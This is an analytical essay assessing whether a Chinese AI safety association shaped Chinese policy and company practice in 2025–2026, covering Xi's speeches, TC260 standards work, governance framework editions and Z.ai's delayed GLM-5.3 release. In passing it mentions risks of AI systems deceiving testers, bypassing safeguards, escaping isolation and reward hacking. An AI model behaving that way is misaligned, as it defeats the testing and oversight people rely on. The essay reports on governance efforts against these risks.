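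Xi's language became more specific in 2026. In January, he warned about future technologies in general at another Politburo study session. At the World AI Conference in July, he explicitly mentioned "loss of control" (失控), his first known reference to that risk for AI in particular, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. According to the same source, neither the speech nor other policy signals clearly show that Chinese leaders share the safety community's worry about alignment, meaning whether a model's aims match its developers' aims.

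Some of Xi's wording can be traced to documents that predate the association. He distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. The standards committee TC260 had used similar categories, inherent and derivative risks, in its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. His call to keep AI always under human control also repeats the 2021 ethical norms from Xue Lan's advisory body. Xue may well deserve some credit for that idea's success, but for work done four years before he introduced the association in Paris.

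The timing in Shanghai also counts against a direct effect, because Xi gave his speech on 17 July 2026, the day before the association held its closed-door workshop.

### The standards committee

The argument based on shared people is strongest for TC260. Its AI safety working group was announced in March 2026, with Zhou as chair and Wei as a vice-chair. The group took over AI safety from a broader group on emerging technologies, which also dealt with quantum computing. AI Safety in China described the change as a sign that the committee was giving AI safety a higher priority. Part of the new group's job is to propose a structured system of AI safety standards. TC260 had published a first plan for such a system in January 2025 to implement its 2024 framework, but by spring 2026 it had not updated the plan to match the newer framework.

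Two people listed on the association's website therefore help decide which AI safety standards China writes next, which is more domestic influence than the association has ever had in its own name. However, both men were obvious candidates anyway because their institutions work on testing models. *AI Safety in China*'s account of the group's creation does not mention the association.

Zhou had called for work on frontier risks, but the group's early agenda was more practical. In April TC260 gave priority to humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails, personal data, security grading for AI applications and assessments of organisations' security practices. None of these items is specifically about biological weapons or loss of control. The committee then published a 90-page report on AI agents that identifies 11 security threats, mostly everyday ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.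 The report also covers limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which AI Safety in China interpreted as a sign of some concern about losing control.

The governance framework shows a similar mix of members' influence and older official concern. The first edition already included the possibility that AI might become self-aware and escape human control, so the association could not have introduced that idea. China's cybersecurity emergency response team brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies for the second edition, in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration (CAC). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the second edition as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

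Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, an association member, explained the second edition in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reported that he called it a "major leap" that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. The regulator evidently values the laboratory's expertise, since it published the commentary. But the commentary doesn't show that Wang helped draft the document, and he wrote as a member of the laboratory rather than on behalf of the association.

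The third edition, released in September 2026, covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their testers, bypass safeguards or escape from isolated environments, but it sets no compulsory thresholds for the most powerful models, as the Russian security site SecurityLab reported in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (2026). Yao and the Shanghai laboratory have been describing similar dangers, but by then these were also common subjects in foreign research and the news.

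The CAC issued its own warnings about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, which Concordia AI reported on 10 September 2026. Nothing public connects these warnings to the association, but one of its experts, Zeng Yi, could plausibly have influenced them. In November 2025, he and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report warned of misuse in chemical, biological and nuclear fields and proposed international procedures for halting a model's deployment in an emergency. AI Safety in China said the report could shape the regulator's views because of the conference's close ties to the CAC. It also noted that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI, and concluded that experts rather than political leaders were driving the discussion of frontier risks at the conference.

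CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse at the association's July 2025 session, but CAICT's 58-page report on AI safety that November did not discuss those risks. CAICT ranked problems in the report by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated loss of control over a future general intelligence a "medium-low priority" because it would be very harmful but seemed unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, CAICT added misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. Yu's speech may have helped bring about that change, but if the association had real influence over its members, it should have shown first in the November report.

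### What companies did in 2026

The clearest change in company practice came from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 14 August 2026 it announced its GLM-5.3 model and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Z.ai's stated reason was the model's skill at hacking. The company reported that the model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws in code, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests turning flaws into working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent against Mythos 5's 78.0 per cent. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* noted that nobody had independently verified these results at the time. Z.ai gave the model to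 a small group of partners first and planned to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users.

Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told The Standard that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying the release of weights. That makes the two-week delay an important precedent, although it gave defenders only a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

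Z.ai had several reasons to act that did not involve the association. It was one of the few Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul pledge. Its plan resembled Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme to give vetted organisations access to Mythos, and The Standard noted that its announcement echoed Anthropic's language. Z.ai also had a commercial motive. It presented GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to closed models and offered to check open-source projects for flaws. A reputation for careful release would help it promote the model to Western developers, who had already begun to use Z.ai's models.

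Other companies took safety measures that autumn. Concordia AI's newsletter reported on 15 October that ByteDance had a new safety department. The same issue described how DeepSeek was reducing reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. On 29 October the newsletter reported that Moonshot AI had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models. There is no public evidence that the association prompted any of these measures.

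The association's commitments probably did not cause Kimi's limits, because Moonshot, Kimi's developer, was not among the known signatories. ByteDance's cloud business did sign, and a safety department would fit the promise to set up safety teams. The department will have more effect on company practice if it can delay a product.

The developers of GLM-5.3 and Kimi also both restricted help with hacking, and neither measure is known to cover pathogens or loss of control. This matches CAICT's ranking of risks better than it matches the association's Paris initiative, with its language about catastrophe and human survival. Hacking is already a problem, and companies can check the evidence for it. When CAICT tested 15 Chinese coding models in 2025, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. A result like that is reason enough for a developer to worry,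 without a warning from a diplomat or a Turing Award winner.

Z.ai was also an exception. SemiAnalysis had found safety results at launch for only nine of the hundreds of Chinese releases it examined. SecurityLab reported that three of the nine covered cyberattacks or biology, and that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to including a proper assessment of dangerous capabilities. Where developers published safety results after a release, the median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349. Among reasoning models, which were advancing fastest, 93 per cent of releases had no published safety results. If the association had made companies more open about safety, more than a handful of launches should have included safety results.

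### Growth still comes first

The government's economic plans, by contrast, promote rapid adoption of AI. One state plan aims for use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, SecurityLab reported. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about safety but that their immediate priority was innovation to stimulate growth. AI Frontiers reached the same judgement in October 2025 about both China's domestic policy and its diplomacy.

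China has begun to set rules for what agents may access and remember and which outside tools they may use. These rules protect users and also make it easier for a bank or a hospital to adopt an agent. The government therefore has an economic reason to regulate products that people already use. It has much less reason to slow the training of more powerful models, where acting on the concerns of scientists like Yao would be expensive.

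That difference became clear in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and several American executives endorsed it. SemiAnalysis titled its study of Chinese developers *Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* in response. It concluded that Chinese safety policy affects services already in operation more than it affects how quickly companies develop and release frontier models. CNA reported that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as governable. Policymakers who hold that view will write rules for AI, but they have no obvious reason to halt its development.

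The sceptics have the stronger argument on whether the association has changed policy or practice. Its experts have signed international statements supporting red lines, and officials have started using some of their vocabulary. But as of November 2026, China has not adopted a rule requiring developers to stop at a red line.

### Why timing and shared people prove little

On 18 July 2026 the association held a workshop on frontier safety in Shanghai, and companies sent people. Less than four weeks later, Z.ai announced that it was delaying the release of a model's weights for safety reasons, the first known delay of this kind for a Chinese model. Z.ai also has ties to the association. It grew out of a department at Tsinghua, the association's hub, and one of its founders spoke at the association's Paris launch. However, neither the timing nor these ties show that anyone at the workshop changed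 Z.ai's plans.

Z.ai was following the same events as the rest of the industry. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos models, and governments in several countries were worried about AI-driven hacking. When many people react to the same event, the first to speak can appear to have caused the others' reactions. The speaker in ChinaTalk called Mythos "the bomb that scrambles this equation" and had heard conflicting accounts of how different parts of the Chinese bureaucracy were reacting to it.

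Shared personnel are weak evidence of the association's influence, because its experts already had access to power and would probably take part in China's AI decisions without it. The association may even matter to foreigners because Zhou and Wei help write standards, while TC260 may care very little that they belong to the association.

Better evidence would be a document in which someone credits the association, or at least records what it contributed.

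| Change | Known link to the association's people | Document that would show the association's own part |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | None public | A briefing paper or speaker from the association |
| TC260's AI safety working group, March 2026 | Zhou is chair, Wei a vice-chair | A notice or minutes that name the association as a proposer |
| Second and third editions of the governance framework | A Shanghai AI Laboratory researcher explained the second edition | A list of drafters that includes the association |
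| CAC warnings, September 2026 | Zeng co-led a report for the CAC's conference | A citation of a paper or meeting by the association |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua | A company statement or release policy that cites the association's advice |

Chinese documents do sometimes credit specific meetings or experts' warnings. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the central government warned about AI and chemicals that have both civilian and military uses, and mentioned a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Officials therefore knew about the workshop and thought it worth mentioning. The legal scholar Zhou Hui similarly cited leading AI scientists' warnings when he argued that the State Council should be able to suspend the development of AI that threatens human existence.

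Drafts can also provide evidence of influence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI became less restrictive between the published draft and the final version, so outsiders know that someone's arguments for innovation succeeded. They would need to see the comments from companies, ministries and academics to learn whose arguments those were. The same comparison for a future AI standard could show whether the final text kept a proposal from the association.

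The lack of such documents is only limited evidence that the association has had no influence. Chinese experts often advise officials in private, and a minister who changed his mind after a conversation with Yao or Xue would have no reason to announce it. This makes the hopeful reading hard to disprove, but it also means that its supporters cannot show that the association was behind any particular decision.

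TC260's next plan for AI safety standards may be a better test. Chinese national standards normally list the organisations and people who drafted them. If those lists include the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT but not the association, that would support the view that its members do the domestic work in their own names.
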